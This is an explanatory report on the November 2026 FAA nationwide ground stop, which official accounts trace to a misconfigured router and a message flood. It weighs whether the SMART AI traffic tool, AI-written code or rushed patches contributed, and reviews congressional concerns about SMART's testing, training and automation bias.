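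Duffy's complaint about slow detection is more about how long the failure lasted than what caused it. The day after the stop, he said the cause was either "contractor error or a faulty piece of equipment". Later that week he criticized L3Harris for taking too long to find and contain the problem. In the Senate he said the company's technicians at El Dorado were not properly equipped to monitor the network. Better monitoring might have led engineers to Arkansas within minutes, instead of starting them in Indianapolis, but it probably would not have prevented the flood.

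Duffy accepted some of the blame on the FAA's behalf. When Duckworth pressed him on supervision, he said the FAA had overseen its contractors, but "not to the level we should have", according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). He said it had been hard to find people with the right technical skills. Bedford had earlier said he took "full responsibility".

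Hanson recalled a similar FAA outage in 2009 that delayed 820 flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, one of the companies that later formed L3Harris. That case makes it more plausible that a single device could disrupt traffic over a wide area, and it weakens any claim by the FAA or L3Harris that nobody could have foreseen the risk.

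Despite these differences, Bedford, Duffy and L3Harris all describe a surge of messages that overwhelmed the network during the move from copper to fiber, and HPE does not dispute this. None of the four blames an attack or SMART.

### No final finding yet

As of December 5, 2026, the FAA had not issued a final root-cause finding. *FAA to announce root cause of outage that led ground stoppage* (Gunn, 2026) reported on November 20 that Bedford expected officials to announce one that week. Instead, the next detailed explanations came from L3Harris on November 30 and from Bedford on December 1.

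Bedford's testimony is the most complete account, but it is provisional. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) called the bad router installation the "preliminary root cause". The FAA's written account, dated November 15, still listed the cause as under investigation when Bedford testified. According to EconoTimes, The Washington Post also quoted an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry who said investigators had reached no final determination.

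Duffy testified that L3Harris had not yet given his department the network's logs, the time-stamped records of what each piece of equipment did. L3Harris disputed this, and the disagreement remains unresolved. The logs could show whether the flood began at El Dorado or Amarillo, and whether messages were really traveling in a loop. If Duffy is right, the government reached its explanation without some of the best evidence. But if the department already had the logs, it is harder to see why the main questions were still open almost three weeks after the failure.

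The inquiry also depended heavily on organizations with an interest in the result. The FAA and L3Harris tested the routers from both sites with help from Juniper, Cisco and the FBI, according to a Fox television report by Kite (2026). Of the five, only the FBI had neither run the network nor supplied equipment for it. The hearings did not bring the competing accounts together either. Bedford was the only witness listed for the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Examining the Delivery of the Brand-New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS)*, and Duffy was the only one listed for the Senate Commerce Committee's *Preventing the Next Ground Stop*, so lawmakers there could not ask L3Harris which routers were incompatible or HPE how the installer had configured its device.

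A more independent review may follow. Shortly after Duffy testified, his department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. The inspector general's office is part of the department but works independently of the secretary, and it identified the misconfigured router after the 2009 outage. In a memo, Duffy wrote that a "preliminary internal investigation" had found possible problems with the company's performance and "potential misrepresentations" about its testing, installation and monitoring. These are allegations from an official who had just publicly blamed the company. L3Harris said it welcomed the investigation and would cooperate fully.

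## Do the findings exclude SMART, or AI of any other kind?

The findings rule out both a bad recommendation from SMART and a fault that SMART passed into the controllers' computers as causes of the ground stop. They also make it very unlikely that SMART's data traffic overloaded the FAA telecommunications network, or that the network change that caused the failure was made for SMART's rollout. The FAA has not published the records that would rule out those last two possibilities completely. It also has not explained whether SMART affected the response once the network was failing.

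As for other kinds of AI, several people blamed hurried security patches for that week's outages, but no official or company has linked the FAA failure to such a patch or to AI-written code. Writing after both congressional hearings, Werner (2026) concluded in *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* that AI "doesn't appear to be to blame".

The best evidence that SMART did not cause the outage is how the network recovered. *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the network stabilized after L3Harris cut off El Dorado and Amarillo. That step did not involve SMART. If SMART had been driving the failure, the failure should have continued until someone switched the tool off or disconnected it. However, the FAA has not said whether SMART kept running that evening, and the recovery would be weaker evidence if technicians had also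 shut SMART down.

### A bad recommendation

Bad advice from SMART could have caused the failure only if the specialists, local controllers and airlines had gone along with it. Even then, the likely result would have been crowded airspace or long delays. Controllers instead lost radio channels and had unreliable radar, which a badly chosen route cannot cause.

Bad advice from SMART is unlikely to have sent so many planes into one area that their radio calls overloaded the lines. The old TDM equipment sends empty slots as well as full ones, so a busy controller puts no more load on the line than an idle one. SMART also rerouted only three or four flights a day on average during its trial.

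### A fault in ERAM or STARS

SMART could have damaged the controllers' displays only if it could send data into ERAM or STARS. Ryan reported on the night of the stop that Transportation Secretary Duffy said SMART had no connection to either, and nobody has publicly shown otherwise.

The symptoms also suggest that the cause was not a software fault in ERAM. The trouble spread from the en route centers, which use ERAM, to several approach control facilities, which use STARS, and it affected radio calls, which neither system carries. A software fault in ERAM might have disrupted controllers' displays at the centers, but it would not have silenced radios, and disconnecting a radio site in Arkansas would not have fixed it.

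Duffy's point about ERAM and STARS therefore answers this suspicion well, but not a suspicion about the network itself.

### Extra traffic on the network

SMART's traffic could have contributed to the failure only if it crossed the FAA's network, reached the equipment that failed, and put enough load on that equipment to affect it.

Some of SMART's data probably does cross the network. The FAA shares information through System Wide Information Management (SWIM). Aviation Today's *SWIM Heads for Final Lap* (2014) described SWIM as running on the agency's telecommunications backbone. According to the FAA's *What is the TFMData Service?*, SWIM distributes traffic flow data, including near real-time flight information. SMART needs such data. Flying Magazine's *Get SMART* (2026) noted that the Transportation Department calls the tool an "enhancement" within FMDS, the command center's future software.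 AVI-GO, an aviation news site, lists aircraft positions and flight plans among the data that FMDS will combine. At least some of that information must start at FAA facilities.

It is less clear how the data gets from there to SMART. An FAA technical notice describes two ways users of traffic flow data can connect. Some connect through an FAA gateway and can both receive and publish data, while others receive it through a cloud service. SMART runs in the cloud, so it may use the cloud service. In that case, the FAA might send data out of its network once for many users, and adding SMART would make little difference inside that network. If SMART used a gateway connection or a dedicated line, it would have some traffic of its own on the FAA's side.

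The FAA fact sheet on SMART does not specify the connection, and no public document appears to show whether that connection shares any equipment with the circuits that failed. The description of SWIM is also 12 years old, and the FAA may have rearranged the system since then.

Even a shared path would not be enough to implicate SMART. The flood was 200 to 250 connection attempts a second, but a working data feed normally connects once and keeps the connection open. SMART would have produced a similar flood only if its own connections had kept failing and retrying. Two hundred data streams retrying once a second would make 200 attempts a second only if each stream had its own connection, which is not necessarily the case. The FAA also traced the attempts to equipment at a radio site and a radar site, not to SMART's servers.

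Another explanation requires no traffic from SMART. Ryan (2026) reported in *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* that Antonio Neri, HPE's chief executive, said the Juniper device had an unnecessary multicasting feature switched on. Multicasting lets a device send one message to many others at once. Duffy said of the 69 similar devices, "We've stopped their ability to broadcast," so he and Neri were probably describing the same function. If so, a single badly configured device could have reached equipment far from Arkansas on its own.

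A smaller contribution from SMART is harder to exclude. SMART might have used up spare capacity, leaving the old equipment unable to survive a flood it would have handled a week earlier. But SMART had been in national use for three days without any reported network trouble, and the network had problems before the tool was in use anywhere. Shepardson (2026) reports in *US FAA says error messages in telecommunications circuit prompted shift to backup* that error messages on a circuit at a Philadelphia facility prompted a switch to a backup fiber line in September. The switch was on a Sunday, the day before the cable cut and SMART's first launch.

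Traffic records could show whether SMART used up the affected equipment's spare capacity, but the FAA has not published them. If the load on that equipment barely changed when the FAA expanded SMART on November 10, the tool did not use up that capacity.

### Network changes for the rollout

SMART could also have contributed without sending any data. New software often needs new lines, routers or settings, and engineers can break a network while adding them. This would explain the ground stop only if someone changed the network to accommodate SMART and that change helped cause the flood.

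The work at El Dorado belonged to a different program from SMART. L3Harris was replacing old routers and moving the site from copper to fiber, as it was doing across the country. Burke quotes FAA administrator Bryan Bedford calling the router replacement "ordinary course-of-business stuff". The fiber program is too large to have started with SMART. The FAA had finished 3,700 conversions by December 1, 162 days after it announced the SMART contract. Completing them all in that time would have required about 23 a day.

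SMART also had no obvious need for the El Dorado upgrade. That site handles radio calls between controllers and pilots, and the FAA's descriptions of the tool do not list radio calls as an input. Amarillo is less clear, because it is a radar site and SMART uses flight paths. But L3Harris finished similar work there about three weeks before the stop, when SMART was in use only around Washington, Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami.

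The dates of the work at El Dorado help less to exclude SMART than they seem to, and the nature of the work is better evidence. A technician first tried to install the device on October 21, 20 days before SMART went nationwide on November 10. That attempt can't have been a reaction to the rollout, but it could have been preparation for it, since engineers normally prepare a network before a launch, and the Washington trial had already begun on September 21.

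The FAA may have added connections for SMART elsewhere, such as at its command center or at some en route centers, and these could have made the network more fragile. It probably needed few, because SMART runs in the cloud and its specialists work at a single location near Washington, according to Ortutay and Funk.

The "three different elements" in Bedford's testimony could in principle include a change made for SMART, though nothing he is reported to have said suggests it. The work orders for El Dorado and Amarillo, and a list of network changes made in the weeks before November 13, would show whether anyone had altered the network for the tool.

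### A slower or worse response

SMART could also have added to the delays after the flood began, by distracting staff at the command center or by giving them misleading forecasts based on outdated radar data. This would not make it the cause of the ground stop.

SMART could have delayed the ground stop order only briefly, because the FAA stopped departures about 24 minutes after the trouble began at 3:30 p.m. Finding the flood then took much longer, but that was a job for network technicians, and SMART is not a network monitoring tool.

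SMART is more likely to have affected how staff handled the diversions and the restart. The FAA says the tool helps manage ground stops and, in its fact sheet, promises faster recovery from weather and congestion, so the command center had good reason to consult it that evening. Staff outside the trial areas had been using it for only three days. House Democrats had complained in October that frontline workers received "limited training and information" during the deployment, Ortutay and Funk reported.

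None of the published accounts describes what SMART recommended during the failure or whether anyone followed its recommendations, so it might have helped, done harm or gone unused. The hearings concentrated on the network, and finding out would require a review of the command center's own decisions. A simpler explanation for most of the disruption is that planes and crews were out of place.

### AI-written code

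The theory that AI-written code caused the outages became prominent through Homeland Security Secretary Mullin's television interview, which Tangermann reported. Mullin offered no evidence, and the next day said the FAA's problem was separate.

To apply the theory to the ground stop, investigators would need to show that AI-written code, either in the equipment that failed or in the settings L3Harris loaded onto it, set off the flood. No public account mentions any such code. In testimony reported by NPR, Bedford described a forced installation by a human technician. HPE says its device worked as configured. If that is true, it also makes a newly introduced bug in that device's software less likely.

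AI's involvement in the configuration is harder to rule out. Nobody has publicly explained who prepared the device's settings, why multicasting was on, or whether the technician used any software to write the commands. Many engineers now use AI for such work, but people have misconfigured routers for decades without it, as a technician did before the FAA's 2009 outage.

### Hurried security patches

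A better-supported theory concerns patches, software updates that fix security flaws. AI models now find these flaws very quickly, and attackers can use similar models, so organizations rush to install patches before fully testing them. A patch installed this way can break something else.

*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Washington Sun report that Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) had blamed rushed fixes for the outages in private talks with members of Congress. The report relied on three unnamed people familiar with the talks. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the intelligence committee, gave a similar account on the record, linking botched patches to the NSA's outage and to "banking outages" (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Neither account attributes the FAA failure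 to a patch.

The volume of patches makes the theory plausible. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in its October update, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, quoted Yuval Itzchakov, a security company executive, as saying that emergency patches go into core infrastructure "within hours", often without full testing. The patches can also change network components that everything else depends on.

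This is good evidence that patching had become riskier, but it can't show what caused a particular outage. Some of the people quoted sell security products and benefit when customers worry about patching.

Commentators soon included the FAA in the theory. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, reported the cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth's warning of a "vulnpocalypse", under a headline about four major systems that had broken in six days. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, listed the ground stop among seven outages and wrote that most had followed "an upgrade or a fix gone wrong". That is accurate, but it groups upgrades with fixes. The FAA failure followed an equipment upgrade, which need not have anything to do with a security flaw. Kuo (2026), in *Patch Me If You Can*, also included the ground stop but acknowledged that the official explanations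 for the week's outages included a network upgrade and a router.

Officials added to the confusion. In accounts of the FAA failure, the details closest to the theory are Mullin's remark about "patches" on the night of the stop and the network update that CBS News reported. But Mullin did not mention a security flaw or say that AI had helped find one, and he was probably using "patches" loosely to mean the upgrade work.

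The timetable at El Dorado also doesn't fit an emergency patch. L3Harris waited 23 days between its two attempts, and no one has reported that a newly discovered flaw made the job urgent.

AI could still have contributed indirectly, if worries about AI-assisted attacks encouraged the FAA to replace its routers more quickly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that advances in computing were making old systems age faster. But the agency already had strong reasons to replace the routers, including the cost of maintaining a 1980s network, and no public evidence shows that such worries affected the schedule at El Dorado.

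### The software change L3Harris requested

L3Harris asked a router manufacturer for a software change after the failure, as a longer-term remedy. The request is not evidence that a bad patch caused the flood on November 13, because the change had not yet been written.

The request suggests that the existing software handles some situation badly, such as a surge of messages from a different type of router. L3Harris has not described the change. If the software belongs to the FAA's 20-year-old Cisco routers, most of it probably predates AI coding tools, although old routers can run newer software. A years-old fault would fit L3Harris's statement that long testing had failed to reveal the incompatibility, but not a theory that someone had just installed a hurried fix.

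## What concerns about SMART remain?

Most objections to SMART predate the ground stop, and attributing the stop to a router fault does not resolve them. Critics asked how the FAA had tested the tool and trained its staff, and whether people would rely too heavily on its advice. The usual reply is that SMART only advises the people who make the decisions. That is a good answer to the fear that software would direct planes, but it does not show that the advice is sound or that people will notice when it is wrong.

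### The audit request

On October 13, 2026, House Democrats asked Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to review SMART. Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*, reported that 23 members of the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee signed the letter to Orice Brown, the GAO's acting head. The Democrats' press release, carried by Targeted News Service, most prominently named Representatives Rick Larsen, the committee's senior Democrat, and André Carson.

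The signers wanted the GAO to examine how the FAA had developed and deployed SMART, how it had managed the tool's safety risks, and what numerical measures it uses to judge the tool, according to *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026).

Their letter said that frontline safety workers "apparently had little to no input" into SMART's development and had received little training. It also warned that SMART might interfere with experienced controllers' decisions and might "hallucinate safety-critical information". The FAA could refute the claims about input and training with meeting records and training logs. The warnings are harder to settle because they depend on how the tool performs and how people respond to it.

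The GAO does not appear to have said publicly whether it will do the audit. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) mentioned the request on November 24 but reported no decision. Even if the GAO accepted at once, its audits usually take many months. Johnsson predicted closer scrutiny of SMART if Democrats won the House in November, and their midterm victory makes such scrutiny more likely.

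### The request for a pause

Four days before the audit request, a larger group of House Democrats had sent a letter asking the FAA to stop using SMART until it answered their questions. Six members led the letter, five of them from Maryland or Virginia, according to Representative Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause* (2026). One of them, Don Beyer, had called for an immediate suspension on the day SMART launched. By October 2, "a good conversation" with FAA administrator Bryan Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries, according to Graham's *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). A week later he still helped lead the letter, which asked for controller feedback and independently verified testing.

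In the letter that Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, the lawmakers asked whether the FAA had signed a Safety Risk Management Document, the agency's formal record of a change's hazards and how it will control them. They also asked whether anyone had skipped review steps to meet the September 21 launch date, and how well SMART works in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage.

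The lawmakers also asked whether the Transportation Department had classified SMART as high-impact under a White House budget office memo on federal uses of AI. The memo puts AI in "traffic control systems" in that category, which requires testing before deployment, an independently reviewed impact assessment and enough training for operators. The department might use the reply that SMART only advises to argue that the tool controls nothing and is therefore not high-impact. It would then have less of an obligation to show how it tested SMART.

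The letter also described the Washington launch as the start of a 90-day evaluation, to be followed by wider use. An evaluation of that length starting on September 21 would have ended on December 20, but the FAA took SMART nationwide 40 days before then. The lawmakers may have misunderstood the plan, or the FAA may have continued its evaluation while it expanded.

Larsen and 23 other House Democrats wrote again on November 24. They criticized the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" and said they had still received no substantive proof that the FAA had validated it. "Largely untested" is somewhat unfair, since the tool's trial included 180 rerouted flights, but the FAA has not published a comparison with flights routed without the tool.

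The FAA declined to comment on the new letter and said it would respond directly to the lawmakers, according to *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The lawmakers had set a deadline of November 30, so the agency may have sent an answer that the public has not seen.

All the signers are Democrats, and the October letters came a few weeks before an election, so they had political reasons to criticize a signature Trump administration program. But their main requests are for documents that either exist or do not. A safety assessment signed before September 21 would satisfy several of these requests, and the FAA would have an obvious reason to publish it.

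### How far "people decide" goes

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and said at its launch that a human will always manage the airspace. Phillip Buckendorf, who heads the developer, ASI, told NPR that "the AI does the math", according to Ortutay and Funk. He said the tool is for traffic managers, who plan the flow of planes across the country, and that they decide whether to take its advice.

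This refutes the most alarming version of the objection. If SMART sends too many flights toward one piece of airspace, controllers there still keep the planes apart. Software that would take over that job is still experimental. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), by researchers including members of a project at NATS, a British air traffic control company, reports that no system in use automates controllers' decisions. It concludes that such automation "still seems distant" despite 50 years of research.

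A bad plan can still make controllers' work harder. They may have to put planes into holding patterns, find new routes at short notice and talk to more pilots at once, which leaves less time to notice other problems. They can refuse a recommendation beforehand, but only if they can tell it is bad.

One concern is hallucination, which usually refers to language models making up facts. There is no public evidence that SMART contains a language model, but an ordinary forecasting model can also be wrong, for instance by predicting that a gap in a storm will stay open when it is about to close. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists several ways that AI aids in air traffic control can fail, including receiving incorrect data, solving one conflict while creating another, and lacking information that the controller has. For example, a supervisor might know that a controller has just gone home sick,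 while SMART's staffing data still shows a full shift.

Controllers' own views are less clear. Their union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, represents about 14,000 people, roughly 3,000 of them trainees. Its clearest public comment on SMART seems to be its president's remark in April, before the contract and the rollout, that humans will separate airplanes. In their October 9 letter, lawmakers asked whether the FAA had consulted the union and met its bargaining obligations. The union's silence since then is not evidence of support or opposition.

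The union has been much more vocal about staffing. It told Congress in 2015 that the shortage of controllers had reached a crisis level and that the FAA had missed its hiring targets five years in a row. SMART can help plan around an understaffed facility, but it doesn't add controllers. In *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, Rose (2026) reported a similar criticism at the launch, that the tool would not solve air traffic control's bigger problems.

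### Over-reliance on automated advice

Leaving decisions to people is a safeguard only if they judge each recommendation on its merits. Research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and discount evidence against it, gives some reason to doubt that they will. The October 9 letter raised this concern and argued that overworked people are especially prone to the bias.

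*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of the problem in settings such as aviation. People act on wrong advice, and they overlook hazards that the system failed to flag. The right to refuse lets a traffic manager reject a bad route from SMART, but it doesn't help when SMART fails to give a warning. If staff come to depend on the tool to find congestion, they may stop looking for it themselves.

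*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

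These numbers do not apply directly to air traffic control. The researchers invented the suggestions, and a real tool that was wrong 30% of the time would soon lose its users' trust. Traffic managers also work with colleagues and can see within hours how a plan turns out. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that experts will catch most errors.

Other evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting automation bias had used paid online workers, who knew little about the task and had little stake in the result. Three studies of experts doing work that resembled their jobs found much weaker evidence of this bias, and four found none. FAA specialists are experts with a strong reason to care, so they may do much better than volunteers judging unfamiliar cases.

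Working conditions matter as well as expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labeled as coming from AI and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. If a specialist can accept a SMART route with one click but has to write an explanation to reject it, the design will favor acceptance. The FAA has not published the steps for accepting or rejecting a route.

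*Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study using simulated ship collisions, draws on a model with four influences on how much people depend on automated advice:

- how reliable the aid is;
- how hard the problem is;
- how well users can understand what the aid is doing;
- whether it only describes a situation or also recommends an action.

SMART does recommend actions, and rerouting traffic around storms is hard. The FAA has not published enough information to judge the tool on the other two.

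Several people review a SMART recommendation, which should help if they check it separately. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that specialists, local controllers and airline dispatchers would each catch half of all bad recommendations. If they judge independently, one in eight gets through:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

Adding reviewers does little good if they defer to one another. If controllers and dispatchers assume that the specialists have already done the checking, up to half of the errors could get through.

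The published acceptance rates can't show which of these is happening. Atlanta-area facilities accepted 50 of 58 recommendations on November 4, or 86%. If three of the 58 were bad, staff could have reached that rate by rejecting those three and five good ones, or by accepting all three and rejecting eight good ones. Records of the refusals would be much more informative than the rate. The lawmakers asked in October how the FAA records refusals and whether it evaluates them.

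A facility that distrusts SMART might make the opposite mistake, turning down good routes and delaying passengers unnecessarily. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, which gives air traffic control as an example, calls accepting wrong advice "misuse" and rejecting correct advice "disuse". Better training should reduce both, because staff would know when the tool tends to be right.

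The November 24 letter also mentioned reports that the FAA may have retaliated against staff who questioned the fast rollout on safety grounds. These are allegations, and the letter's signers wanted the agency to answer them. If they are true, they weaken the FAA's main defense of SMART, because employees who fear punishment for criticizing the tool may hesitate to reject its advice.

### Verifying a tool with no close equivalent

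Mike O'Donnell, a safety consultant and former senior FAA official who spent 17 years at the agency, supports using AI with "proper guardrails and backstops". He told Ortutay and Funk that the FAA needs a way to verify SMART's output so that controllers do not receive wrong information. He advised against trusting the tool too much until it had repeatedly proved reliable, which he said would "take a while".

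The FAA could do much of this without risking any flights. It could compare each forecast with the traffic and weather that followed, and give the tool outdated or incomplete data to see whether it warns its users. It could also have SMART make recommendations that nobody acts on and compare them with traffic managers' decisions. The FAA may have done some or all of this before September 21, but the lawmakers wrote two months later that they had not seen the proof.

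The agency also can't draw on another country's experience with such a tool. Michael McCormick, the former FAA manager, who now teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told Ortutay and Funk that no other country has a working AI tool like SMART. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, is testing a system, and several manufacturers are building prototypes. Airlines had already used ASI's earlier product for years, but any weakness that appears only when a national authority uses such a tool will probably appear first in the United States.

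### SMART since the ground stop

SMART apparently stayed in use after November 13. Nobody has reported a pause, and both Ryan and Reuters described it on November 24 as a working system. The FAA concluded that SMART played no part in the ground stop, and there is no public sign that the agency reviewed the tool further because of it. The Transportation Department's request to its inspector general concerns L3Harris, the network contractor.

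The November 24 letter included a question about what backups would keep air traffic control reliable if SMART failed. For now, the backups are probably the FAA's older traffic management software and the people who know how to use it. By the time the agency has replaced that software, some traffic managers may never have planned traffic for a stormy day without SMART, so the agency would need to keep practicing for SMART outages.

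Bedford testified before a House subcommittee on December 1, the day after the lawmakers' deadline. *FAA Upgrade Called 'Absolute Failure' During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing* (Skinner, 2026) does not mention SMART, and reports of Duffy's Senate testimony the next day likewise focus on the network. Someone may have raised the tool briefly, but it was not a main subject of either hearing.

Representative Troy Nehls, the Texas Republican who chairs the subcommittee, instead criticized NextGen, an earlier modernization program, saying the FAA had spent billions on it and deployed less than 20% of it. Bedford assured him that the new overhaul would not repeat that failure. Republicans are thus pressing the FAA to deliver new technology faster, while Democrats want it to show that it did not introduce SMART too quickly. If the FAA kept to the 90-day evaluation described in the October 9 letter,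 results could follow soon after December 20.
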